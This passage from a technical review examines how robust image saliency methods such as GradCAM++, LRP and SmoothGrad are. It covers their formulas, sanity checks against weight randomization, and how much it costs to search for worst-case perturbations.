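GradCAM gives every location an equal say in a feature map's weight. GradCAM++, whose aim is to handle several objects in one image better, counts only positive gradients and weights each location separately:

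$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\max\!\Big(0, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big), \qquad a^k_{ij} = \frac{S''}{2S'' + S'''\sum_{p,q}A^k_{pq}}$$

Here $S''$ and $S'''$ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$. The ratio becomes unstable when the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel. If $S''$ is 1 and the term containing $S'''$ is $-1.99$, the ratio is 100. If that term changes to $-2.01$, the ratio becomes $-100$.

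Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens under global attention because every patch affects the score through a shared softmax. The third-order term then combines many contributions with different signs, which can cancel the second-order term. They expect the denominator to stay away from zero when attention is local, because fewer contributions enter. The results fit this account, since GradCAM++ is as stable as GradCAM on Swin-B and PVT-v2 but much less stable on ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S.

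The way software usually computes the ratio suggests a simpler explanation. Instead of calculating higher derivatives, it treats the score as the exponential of a function that is linear in the activations. With $g$ as the gradient of that function, the ratio becomes

$$a^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum_{p,q}A^k_{pq}}$$

In a convolutional network, activations after a ReLU are never negative, and GradCAM++ uses only positive gradients, so its denominator, $2 + g\sum A$, is at least 2. Transformer features can be negative, which allows the denominator to reach zero. On networks that average their last features, $g\sum A$ equals $w_k$ times the average activation. This is probably too small to cancel the 2, which would explain why Swin-B avoids the problem even though its features can be negative.

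A few extreme images inflate GradCAM++'s mean on ViT-B/16, but its median is still about eight times GradCAM's. GradCAM++ also produced constant maps for 12 of the 100 images in the rerun on ViT-B/16 and for 78 on MaxViT-S. Unstable weights can cause this by making the weighted sum negative at every location, which the final ReLU then sets to zero. On ViT-B/16, the brightest pixel of GradCAM++ fell inside the object's box for only 49 percent of images.

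### A search for the worst perturbation

In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) searched for the perturbation that changed the saliency map most without changing the predicted class, using CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of face photographs. Integrated gradients was the most robust method. They say GradCAM is vulnerable when the loss surface is highly curved, because GradCAM relies on the gradient at a single image, whereas integrated gradients averages gradients over many images.

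This order is the reverse of what Tredowicz and colleagues found under natural perturbations. A search can find a perturbation that moves activations from one cell to another, which random noise is unlikely to do. Image size may also matter. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-20, whose last feature maps normally have 8 by 8 cells for a 32-by-32 image. Each cell then covers only 4 by 4 pixels, so the coarse grid hides much less.

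Curvature can't be the full explanation, though. A standard ResNet-20 averages its last feature maps and applies one linear layer, so GradCAM's weights for a logit are the same for every input, regardless of curvature. Curvature can change the weights if the map explains a probability or uses an earlier layer. For a logit map at the last layer, the attack must work by changing the activations.

### Noise in the gradients instead of the image

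He, Pan and Yao (2025), in *CF-CAM*, found GradCAM to be the least stable of four related methods, but they added noise to the gradients, not the image. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays and added Gaussian noise at its last convolutional layer. The SSIM between GradCAM maps with and without the noise was about 0.2 at every noise level. For GradCAM++ and Smooth GradCAM++, which adds SmoothGrad's averaging, SSIM fell from about 0.8 to 0.65 as the noise increased. Their own method, CF-CAM, was the most stable. It groups similar feature maps and smooths the gradients within each group.

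This doesn't contradict the evidence that GradCAM is stable on ResNet-50 when the image changes. He and colleagues justify the test by saying that noisy images lead to noisy gradients. In a standard ResNet-50, however, the gradients of a logit with respect to the last feature maps don't depend on the image, so the test changes the one part of GradCAM that input noise can't affect.

GradCAM's score hardly varied with the noise level, which suggests that even the weakest noise overwhelmed the real gradients. Its weights would then be essentially random, some positive and some negative. GradCAM++ keeps only positive gradients, so strong noise gives every feature map a positive weight of roughly similar size. The result is close to a sum of the activations, which the noise doesn't change. CF-CAM's weights are also always positive, because it passes them through a softmax. A high score in this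 test can therefore mean that a map makes little use of the gradients, which tie it to a particular class.

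## Why does LRP appear more robust, and is it a merit?

LRP is a family of rules for passing the class score back through a network, and its stability depends on the rule. One common rule gives nearly the same map as the gradient multiplied by the input, including its jumps. Rules that follow only positive contributions give much steadier maps, partly because those maps stay continuous when a ReLU switches, which is a real advantage. But these rules also make the map depend less on the network's later layers, which decide the class.

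### How LRP passes the score back

LRP first gives the output unit a relevance equal to the class score. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and this repeats layer by layer down to the pixels. If the shares each unit passes on add up to its own relevance, the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevance adds up to the class score.

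Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, so that $i$ contributes $a_i w_{ij}$ to $j$. Let $z_j$ be the sum of all contributions to $j$. The epsilon rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. It also absorbs a little relevance, so the total is only approximately conserved. The z+ rule ignores negative contributions:

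$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})_+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})_+}\,R_j, \qquad (u)_+ = \max(0, u)$$

Two other rules lie between these extremes. The gamma rule gives positive contributions extra weight, set by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ it is the epsilon rule, and it approaches the z+ rule as $\gamma$ grows. The beta rule divides $1 + \beta$ times the relevance among the positive contributions and $-\beta$ times the relevance among the negative ones. At $\beta = 0$ it is the z+ rule.

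For example, take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and no biases:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - 3x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad S = 2h_1 + h_2$$

At $(2, 1)$, $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 3 and the score is 5. Both rules give $h_1$ a relevance of 2 and $h_2$ a relevance of 3, but they differ in how they pass $h_1$'s relevance to the inputs. The inputs contribute 4 and $-3$ to $h_1$, which add up to 1. With $\epsilon = 0$, the epsilon rule multiplies each contribution by $h_1$'s relevance and divides by their sum, giving 8 to $x_1$ and $-6$ to $x_2$. The unit $h_2$ adds 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, so the map is $(10, -5)$, which adds up to the score of 5. Under the z+ rule, $x_1$ receives all of $h_1$'s relevance because it made the only positive contribution, so the map is $(4, 1)$, which has the same sum.

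### Why epsilon-LRP is close to gradient × input

The gradient of the score in this example is $(5, -5)$, and multiplying it by the input $(2, 1)$ gives $(10, -5)$, exactly the epsilon-rule map. This is no coincidence. Suppose each unit's relevance equals its activation times the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, $R_j = a_j g_j$. This is true at the output, where the gradient is 1. When a unit is on, its activation equals $z_j$, which cancels the denominator if $\epsilon = 0$. When it is off, it has no relevance to pass on. Therefore

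$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{on}} w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i g_i$$

and the same relation holds one layer further back, all the way to the pixels. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that the equality holds for networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, and classify this version of LRP as a gradient method. Biases don't break the equality if they count towards $z_j$, but they take a share of the relevance, so the pixels may no longer add up to the score.

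This is why a score for "LRP" means little unless the rule is specified. In the noise test by Dombrowski and colleagues, LRP had a correlation of 0.91 on the original ReLU network, while gradient × input had 0.44, so their LRP maps can't have come from the epsilon rule with a negligible $\epsilon$.

In the example, $h_1$ switches off when $x_2$ passes $4/3$. The table compares the maps just before and just after that border:

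| Input | Score | Epsilon rule, $\epsilon = 0$ | Epsilon rule, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | z+ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1.33)$ | 3.35 | $(10, -6.65)$ | $(2.02, 0.87)$ | $(2.02, 1.33)$ |
| $(2, 1.34)$ | 3.34 | $(2, 1.34)$ | $(1.73, 1.16)$ | $(2, 1.34)$ |
| L2 distance between the maps | | 11.3 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

As $h_1$ approaches zero, so does its relevance. With $\epsilon = 0$, the rule divides this relevance by an equally small $z_1$, so the inputs keep receiving large amounts until the unit switches off, when these drop abruptly to zero. An $\epsilon$ of 0.25 stops the denominator from shrinking to zero and turns the jump into a steep slope. The z+ rule divides by the positive contributions alone, which are still 4 at the border, so the inputs' relevance falls gradually to zero. The z+ map is therefore continuous where a ReLU switches, for the same kind of reason as GradCAM's activation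 weighting. Max pooling can still cause jumps, because the relevance goes to whichever location has the largest activation.

However, the steadier map is less informative about $x_2$. At $(2, 1)$, setting $x_2$ to zero raises the score from 5 to 10. The epsilon rule gives $x_2$ a relevance of $-5$, which matches this change exactly, but the z+ rule gives it 1, as if $x_2$ supported the class. Just past the border, both rules give $x_2$ the same misleading positive score. The z+ map is steady across the border because it is wrong about the direction of $x_2$'s effect on both sides.

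### How large relevance can become

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's weights. If each of 16 weight matrices can at most double a vector's length, the gradient can be up to $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, times as long at the pixels as at the output. LRP's z+ rule instead divides each unit's relevance among the units in the layer below, in non-negative fractions that add up to one, so the total relevance never grows, however large the weights are.

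Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, turn this into a precise statement. They start from a total relevance of 1 instead of the class score, and bound the range in which any pixel's relevance can lie in a network with $n$ layers:

| Method | Width of the range |
|---|---|
| Beta rule, $\beta = 0$ (z+) | $1$ |
| Beta rule, $\beta > 0$ | $2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}$ |
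| Gradient | $2L^{n-1}\,\lVert W_1\rVert_2 \cdots \lVert W_n\rVert_2$ |

Here $W_1$ to $W_n$ are the weight matrices, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, which is 1 for a ReLU. Neither beta-rule bound depends on the weights, but for $\beta > 0$ the bound grows quickly with depth. For $\beta = 1$ and 16 layers, it is about 3.2 billion. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Each layer multiplies the sum of the absolute values by at most $1 + 2\beta$, so the range can't exceed $(1+2\beta)^n$, which is about 43 million here and still far too high to be a useful guarantee. For the gamma rule, Binder and colleagues also require $\gamma$ to be large enough compared with the ratio of negative to positive contributions, so that bound depends indirectly on the weights.

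They use the range to determine how many maps of randomly altered copies of an image to average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded random numbers, an average of

$$m = \frac{(\text{range})^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

maps brings a given pixel within $t$ of its exact average with probability at least $1 - \delta$. But even a range of 1 is large compared with the score of a typical pixel. If a total relevance of 1 is spread over 50,176 pixels, each has about 0.00002 on average, and guaranteeing an error no larger than that with 95 percent probability takes about 4.6 billion maps. The formula helps to compare rules, but it is no guide to how many copies SmoothGrad or its LRP equivalent needs in practice.

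Limiting a map's magnitude also doesn't limit how much its pattern can change. For example, two non-negative maps that each sum to 1 can assign relevance to entirely different pixels.

#### What the experiments found

Binder and colleagues tested convergence on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For each image, they averaged the maps of $m$ altered copies, repeated this with $m$ different copies, and measured the L2 distance between the two averages. This distance reflects the sampling noise of an averaged map, which depends on how much individual maps vary between copies. It is therefore indirect evidence about robustness to random changes, but not about robustness to an attack.

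Without normalization, the median distance on ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise and 50 copies was 546 times as large for the squared gradient as for the z+ rule. Most of that factor may simply reflect the scale of the two kinds of map. The next table shows the same comparison after scaling each average to unit norm. Each cell is the gradient method's median distance divided by LRP's, first for the squared gradient and then for gradient × input, so values above 1 favour LRP:

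| Network | z+ rule | Beta rule, $\beta = 1$ | Gamma rule, $\gamma = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.6 / 6.8 | 1.1 / 2.9 | 2.5 / 6.6 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S (convolutional) | 4.0 / 7.7 | 1.6 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 7.7 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny (transformer) | 4.1 / 7.4 | 1.8 / 3.2 | 0.4 / 0.7 |

The z+ rule was steadier in every comparison, though by a factor of 3 to 8 rather than hundreds. Allowing negative relevance with $\beta = 1$ removed more than half of this advantage. With random changes of brightness, contrast and colour instead of Gaussian noise, $\beta = 1$ was sometimes slightly less steady than a gradient method, while the z+ rule was still steadier.

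The gamma rule behaved almost exactly like the z+ rule on the two convolutional networks, as expected for such a large $\gamma$, but was much less steady on the transformer. A near-zero denominator could explain this. Suppose a unit's positive contributions sum to 0.001 and its negative ones to $-1$. With $\gamma = 1000$, the denominator is $0.001 - 1 + 1 = 0.001$, and the shares are 1,001 and $-1{,}000$. In a ReLU network, such a unit outputs zero and has no relevance to divide, but many units in a transformer can have negative activations and still pass relevance back. Binder and colleagues did not check whether their condition on $\gamma$ held in these experiments.

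### Do the later layers still matter?

The weight-randomization test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, checks whether a saliency map depends on the trained network. It replaces the weights with random ones layer by layer, usually starting at the output, and compares the new maps with the original. This makes the predictions meaningless, so a map that hardly changes can't be explaining the trained network's predictions.

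Sixt and colleagues ran this test on VGG16 and ResNet-50 with 200 images. LRP with the z+ rule and several related methods produced nearly the same maps (SSIM close to 1) even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers.

They also left the network unchanged and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. Again the z+ maps were almost identical, while the SSIM for methods without this problem was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one image containing a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same.

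#### How positive shares wash out the differences

In the small network above, for example, the z+ rule at $(2, 1)$ passes all of $h_1$'s relevance and two thirds of $h_2$'s to $x_1$. So $x_1$ receives between 67 and 100 percent of the total, whatever non-negative relevance the later layers assign to the two units.

We can now add a layer of two units above them. The first new unit divides its relevance 60/40 between $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the second divides it 30/70. The share of $x_1$ is then 87 percent if all the relevance comes from the first new unit and 77 percent if it all comes from the second. The range has shrunk from 33 percentage points to 10, and each further layer shrinks it again.

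Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Each layer's shares form a non-negative matrix, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the map's scale, which normalization removes. In simulations, the product converged exponentially fast. They also started the backward pass from random vectors. For every affected method, the resulting vectors reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 in at least one network. For the z+ rule, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1 even in a six-layer network.

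The mixing is slower in convolutional layers because each unit passes relevance only to its neighbourhood. Negative relevance can prevent this mixing. The epsilon rule and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, did not converge in this way. But the beta rule with $\beta = 1$ still converged, so some negative relevance isn't always enough.

Many practitioners use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that with this composite on VGG16, randomizing the weights did change the maps, but mainly by brightening or dimming whole areas. The fine pattern within those areas stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite did not solve the problem. Sixt and colleagues accept that this may not matter in some applications, such as brain scans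 where local features are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease.

#### Objections to the randomization test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues list several objections to the randomization test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Randomizing only the top layers leaves the trained features below intact, and strong early activations still dominate the later layers, so even a faithful map may keep much of its pattern. In networks such as ResNets, skip connections also carry early features around the randomized layers. Rescaling maps by their minimum and maximum, or taking absolute values, can distort the comparison. Similarity scores such as SSIM are biased toward noisy methods, because two noisy maps look different whether or not the network has changed.

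Hedström and colleagues averaged each map over 50 perturbed copies of the image before comparing maps, to reduce the effect of noise. This raised the SSIM of gradient methods considerably and barely changed that of the z+ rule. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only about a tenth of the gap.

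Their second remedy randomizes the whole network and measures how much the map's entropy rises, instead of using similarity scores. This assumes that an explanation of a random network should look more random. None of the ten methods reached the level of a random map, and none was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. By this measure, LRP is not clearly less faithful than the alternatives.

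These objections weaken the evidence from randomized weights, but they don't answer the rest of Sixt and colleagues' case. Explaining a different class changes no weights or activations, so features that survive randomization can't account for the identical maps. The test with random relevance vectors doesn't depend on SSIM.

Binder and colleagues suggest that LRP changes little in the randomization test because its bounds don't depend on the size of the weights. This explanation seems too weak, since relevance between 0 and 1 could still be distributed in completely different ways for different weights. The narrowing range in the example above explains the similar patterns more directly.

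*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets such maps as showing what information the network used from the input, not as giving each input a score. On this view, a map that barely changes under randomization could still be useful, but not as a measure of each pixel's importance to a class.

#### SplitLRP

SplitLRP, a recent variant of LRP, shows how extreme the insensitivity can be. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks that have only non-negative weights, without changing its predictions. SplitLRP applies the epsilon rule to this rewritten network.

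They randomized the weights of VGG16's last three layers, which are fully connected. The rank correlation between the SplitLRP maps before and after was between 0.999 and 1.000, compared with 0.08 for gradient × input. Only SSIM fell much, to between 0.45 and 0.56. A change of scale alone could cause this, since multiplying a map by 2.4 lowers its SSIM with the original to about 0.5 without changing the order of any pixels.

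Zimmermann and Loho attribute the result to the very large gradients that non-negative weights produce, which make changes in the last layers insignificant. Sixt and colleagues' theorem suggests a simpler reason. When all weights and activations are non-negative, the z+ rule has no negative contributions to leave out, so it is practically the same as the epsilon rule.

However, ignoring the last layers did not by itself make SplitLRP robust to input changes. When computed at a late convolutional layer, it had a Max-Sensitivity of 0.28, the lowest in the main comparison on VGG16. At an early layer, it had a Max-Sensitivity of 0.87, worse than the 0.52 of ordinary LRP with $\gamma = 0.25$ at the input, even though its rank correlation under randomization was 1.000. The choice of layer therefore affects Max-Sensitivity more than insensitivity to late weights does.

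### The same function can give different maps

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. A gradient depends only on the function, so both networks have the same gradient map, but many LRP rules also depend on how the network computes it. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) warns that under the z+ rule this dependence can give high relevance to pixels that have no influence on the output.

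A two-input example makes this concrete. For non-negative inputs, the following network simply returns $x_1$:

$$S = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\, x_2)$$

At $(1, 3)$, the first unit is 4, the second is 3 and the score is 1. The z+ rule ignores the second unit because it contributes negatively, and assigns all the relevance to the first. It then splits this relevance between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 1 to 3. The map is $(0.25, 0.75)$, so $x_2$ gets three quarters of the relevance even though it has no effect on the score. If the network computed $\max(0, x_1)$ directly, the map would be $(1, 0)$. The epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$ gives $(1, 0)$ for both networks, because the second unit's negative relevance cancels the relevance $x_2$ receives from the first unit.

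Rao and colleagues note that how LRP distributes relevance can also depend on whether batch normalization layers, which rescale activations, are merged with a neighbouring layer or treated as separate layers. A stability score for LRP therefore applies to a specific implementation of the network as well as a specific rule.

Adding a constant to every input causes a related problem, which *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* demonstrated for gradient × input. In the first example network, if we add 1 to both inputs and adjust the two hidden units' biases to compensate, the score and gradient stay the same. But the epsilon-rule map changes from $(10, -5)$ to $(15, -10)$, because the same gradient now multiplies larger inputs. The z+ map changes less, from $(4, 1)$ to $(3.8, 1.2)$ if the biases receive no relevance. The z^B rule for the first layer avoids this problem by measuring each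 pixel from the lowest and highest values it can take, provided those limits shift with the image.

### LRP in a certified evaluation

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence in LRP's favour. It compares 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using pixel-level certificates with an L2 radius of 0.10. Its LRP uses the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0.25$ in the fully connected layers, z^B in the first convolutional layer and z+ in the others.

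In maps computed at the input, RISE had the most certified pixels and LRP came second. The other methods based on backpropagation, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, had almost none. To measure localization, Anani and colleagues combined four images of different classes into one grid and checked how many of the pixels certified as important for a class lay in the correct quarter. To measure faithfulness, they deleted the certified pixels and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. LRP and RISE had the best overall balance of certification, localization and faithfulness.

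The same study shows that a map can have many certified pixels without being informative. At the final layer, plain gradients and guided backpropagation had the most certified pixels on the convolutional networks, but their localization was no better than chance because they produced nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image. On ResNet-18, deleting their certified pixels still lowered the network's confidence steeply. Anani and colleagues suggest that removing pixels in a grid disrupts the prediction even if those pixels aren't the relevant ones, so a nearly constant map can also score well on faithfulness. Localization is the better check, and LRP did much better than chance on it. However, the results cover only 100 images that two of the networks had classified with high confidence, and LRP was not tested on the one transformer.

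Anani and colleagues' LRP composite can localize well even though z+ maps have been found to be almost the same for every class, because it uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, where negative relevance can still distinguish the classes. Rao and colleagues explain how this distinction could carry through to the pixels. A rule that follows positive contributions keeps the sign of the relevance it receives, so if the final layer's map marks the correct quarter as positive, the input map will too. In their grid tests, LRP localized poorly at the input for $\gamma$ up to 0.01 and well at higher values.

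A grid test checks only whether the relevance is in the right quarter, so the composite can pass even if the earlier layers determine almost all the detail within that quarter. The results are harder to reconcile for ResNets, since Sixt and colleagues found that the composite still lost the influence of later layers on ResNet-50. The grids may make the test easier because they are 448 pixels wide instead of 224, which gives the convolutions less opportunity to mix relevance between quarters. A stricter test would compare explanations for two classes with evidence in the same part of an image and check whether the pixel pattern within that part changes.

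## Why is the robustness metric expensive to compute?

A robustness test needs a new saliency map for every perturbation of every image, and some methods take hundreds of model passes per map. Testing one slow method on 1,000 images with 50 perturbations each can occupy a graphics processor (GPU) for almost a week. To save compute, researchers often test only a few random perturbations, which is a poor way to look for the worst case.

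### Counting the passes

If a test uses $N$ images and $K$ perturbations of each, and a method needs $C$ passes through the network per map, the total for a whole comparison is

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{networks}}\ \sum_{\text{methods}} N\,(K+1)\,C$$

The extra 1 is the map of the unchanged image. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* counts the computation in nearly the same way, and warns of very long run times for slow methods. Most of its other metrics test a finished map, so they require computing that map only once. Its infidelity test, for example, takes 1,000 forward passes but no new maps.

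The table gives the number of passes per image for four methods. For the first three, a forward and a backward pass together count as one; for occlusion, a forward pass alone counts as one. The settings for integrated gradients and occlusion come from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 17 explanation methods. Its occlusion patch is 50 pixels wide and moves in steps of 25, so occlusion needs one pass for each of 64 patch positions and one for the original image.

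| Method | Passes per map | 3 perturbations | 50 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 4 | 51 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 30 | 120 | 1,530 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 50 | 200 | 2,550 |
| Occlusion, 64 positions | 65 | 260 | 3,315 |

For the plain gradient, Max-Sensitivity with 50 perturbations therefore takes less compute than an infidelity test with 1,000 passes, but it takes a lot when the explanation method itself is slow to compute.

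In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, one occlusion map took 11.0 seconds on average. At that speed, 1,000 images on one network take about 12 hours with 3 perturbations and 156 hours with 50. Running all 13 methods on every network they apply to would take about 5 days with 3 perturbations and 65 days with 50, if the maps are computed one at a time. Occlusion accounts for about 80 percent of that time.

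The slowest method limits the number of perturbations for all the others, because maxima over different numbers of perturbations aren't comparable. The seven fastest methods that work on every network would need about 22 hours in total with 50 perturbations, whereas occlusion alone needs 98 hours with 3.

#### SmoothGrad's odd timing

Nishankar and colleagues report 20.9 milliseconds for a SmoothGrad map and 31.9 for a plain gradient map, even though SmoothGrad averages several plain gradients. They don't explain the difference. Gradient × input also needs only one gradient but took 22.1 milliseconds, so about 10 milliseconds of the plain gradient's time must come from something other than computing the gradient. VarGrad uses the same kind of noisy gradients as SmoothGrad but took 40.4 milliseconds, and computing a variance instead of a mean can hardly double the time.

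Overheads probably explain these gaps. GPU start-up time may have been counted towards whichever method ran first, or the timer may have stopped before the GPU finished, since the program continues while the GPU works. SmoothGrad could also take barely longer than a single gradient if it used only a few copies and processed them together. Timing the methods in random order after a warm-up, and waiting for the GPU to finish each time, would show which explanation is right.

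The published figure of 20.9 milliseconds per map could lead anyone planning an experiment to badly underestimate the time needed. At that rate, testing SmoothGrad on 1,000 images with 50 perturbations each would take 18 minutes. With 50 noisy copies per map, computed one after another at 22.1 milliseconds each, the same test would take almost 16 hours.

### Why a few random perturbations miss the worst case

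A random direction in the 150,528-dimensional space of 224-by-224 colour images typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with any fixed direction. More draws barely help, since the best of 50 random directions typically reaches about 0.006 and the best of 500,000 about 0.012. The chance that a single draw reaches even 0.1 is less than one in $10^{300}$.

How much this matters depends on how many directions change the map. For a small perturbation $\delta$ of a smooth network, the gradient map changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the class score. If the score is equally curved in $k$ of the $d$ directions and flat in the rest, the worst perturbation changes the map more than a typical random one of the same length by a factor of

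$$\sqrt{d/k}$$

The factor is 388 with one curved direction and about 12 with 1,000. If every direction is equally curved, random perturbations do as well as any search. Nobody knows in advance which case applies to a given network and image.

A random test can underestimate Max-Sensitivity but never overestimate it, because the largest value in a sample can't exceed the true maximum. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), an early version of the article by Yeh and colleagues, still says the measure's main attraction is that random sampling can estimate it robustly. But in high dimensions, repeated estimates can agree closely because nearly all random perturbations have similar effects and the samples all miss the worst one. *FRInGe*, which uses 10 perturbations, more cautiously describes its score as a sampled approximation, not a worst-case bound.

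Huang and colleagues measured the shortfall directly. They gave random sampling and a genetic algorithm, described below, the same budget of 500,000 samples per image, and averaged Max-Sensitivity over 100 images:

| Dataset | Values per image | Random sampling | Genetic algorithm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 8.5 |
| CelebA | 12,288 | 11.3 | 192.2 | 17.0 |

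The gap widens with the number of values, as the argument about dimensions predicts, but the datasets also differ in their networks and perturbation radii. Random sampling used 10,000 times as many draws here as the 50 in a typical test.

### Searching with gradients

A search that follows the slope of its objective needs far fewer steps. Suppose it tries to maximize half the squared distance between the plain gradient maps $M(x+\delta)$ and $M(x)$. The slope with respect to $\delta$ is

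$$H(x+\delta)\,\big(M(x+\delta) - M(x)\big)$$

The Hessian appears because the map consists of first derivatives, so differentiating it gives second derivatives. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes only a few gradient evaluations, so a search of 100 steps needs a few hundred. The search has to start from a slightly altered image, because the difference between the maps and its slope are both zero at $\delta = 0$.

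In a ReLU network, the slope of a gradient saliency map with respect to the input is zero within each linear region, so Ghorbani and colleagues searched for perturbations on a copy of the network that uses softplus instead. This search works only to the extent that the copy resembles the original. Attacking SmoothGrad takes even more computation, since every step has to differentiate the gradients for all the noisy copies of the input.

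Some methods have no useful derivatives. LIME, for example, first divides the image into segments, and a tiny change in the pixels can abruptly move a segment's border. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that most explanation methods are not differentiable from end to end, but occlusion is an exception because its map consists of differences between class scores. A search could follow the first derivatives of these differences, but it would need a backward pass for every patch position.

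### Searching without gradients

Black-box searches, such as the Bayesian optimization that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used, need only the saliency maps, so they work for any method. Their search used 200 evaluations for each of 100 MNIST digits, which required about 20,000 maps per method, and it was too slow for more than a few ImageNet photographs.

Two hundred evaluations are too few to change each pixel of an MNIST digit even once, so this search can also fall well short of the worst case. LIME and SHAP, a related method, received only 40 evaluations, which should have made them look more stable than they are. LIME still appeared especially unstable. Having fewer evaluations can't explain that, but LIME's own random sampling may have contributed.

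#### SAFARI's genetic algorithm

Huang and colleagues' *SAFARI* computes about 500,000 saliency maps per image. It starts from 1,000 randomly perturbed versions of the image and scores each by how much its map differs from the original's, making the score negative if the predicted class has changed. Versions with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Pairs of parents exchange half their values to create new versions, and random mutations alter some of these. The process repeats for 500 generations.

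On an A100, a data-centre GPU, Huang and colleagues needed 0.062 seconds to compute and compare 1,000 gradient × input maps of CelebA faces. At that speed, the full search of 500 generations takes about half a minute per image. With LIME, the same 1,000 maps took 740 seconds, so the full search would take more than four days for a single face. A smaller search may often be enough, because in their tests the result changed little after 300 generations and populations above 500 brought little improvement.

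The search showed that LIME and SHAP can fail badly too. With the predicted class unchanged, the worst correlation between the original and new maps was close to zero on all three datasets, and raising the number of samples per map from 50 to 500 didn't help. Changes in LIME's segments caused much of its problem. When Huang and colleagues kept the segments fixed, LIME's worst correlation rose to about 0.36 on MNIST and 0.35 on CelebA, but stayed near zero on CIFAR-10.

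A genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, so its result may still be an underestimate. Huang and colleagues show that it beats random sampling, but judging how far it falls below the true maximum would require a comparison with a gradient-based attack.

#### Subset simulation

*SAFARI* also estimates how likely a random perturbation is to change the map drastically. Huang and colleagues count a change as drastic if the correlation between the original and perturbed maps falls below 0.4 while the predicted class stays the same. If this happens once in a million draws, ordinary sampling needs many millions of maps to estimate its probability.

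Subset simulation breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It draws random perturbations, keeps the 10% that changed the map most, and generates new perturbations that change it at least as much. It repeats the last two steps until the correlation falls below 0.4. If one perturbation in ten passes each of six stages, the overall probability is one in a million.

For MNIST, Huang and colleagues report that 15,000 samples gave the same accuracy as 11 million ordinary ones. But this comparison appears to leave out most of the computation. Generating a new sample takes 250 small random steps at their settings, and each step needs a new map. Counting those steps brings the total to about 3 million maps, so the reduction is roughly fourfold instead of 750-fold. For CelebA, where the estimated probability is about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, the method still needs far fewer maps, roughly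 8 million instead of $9 \times 10^{14}$.

Such tiny probabilities are also hard to check. Huang and colleagues compared the method with $10^8$ ordinary samples, which can confirm probabilities only down to about $10^{-8}$. Even a correct probability of $10^{-14}$ doesn't show that a map is safe from an attacker, who searches for those rare perturbations.

### Cheaper tests and what they give up

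#### Averages

Avg-Sensitivity avoids the search problem because it averages over random perturbations instead of finding the worst one. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of draws, regardless of the number of pixels. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) uses this inequality to decide how many random inputs to classify when estimating how often a prediction stays the same. The distance between two unit-norm maps is at most 2, so 738 draws are enough to estimate the average distance within 0.1 with 95 percent probability.

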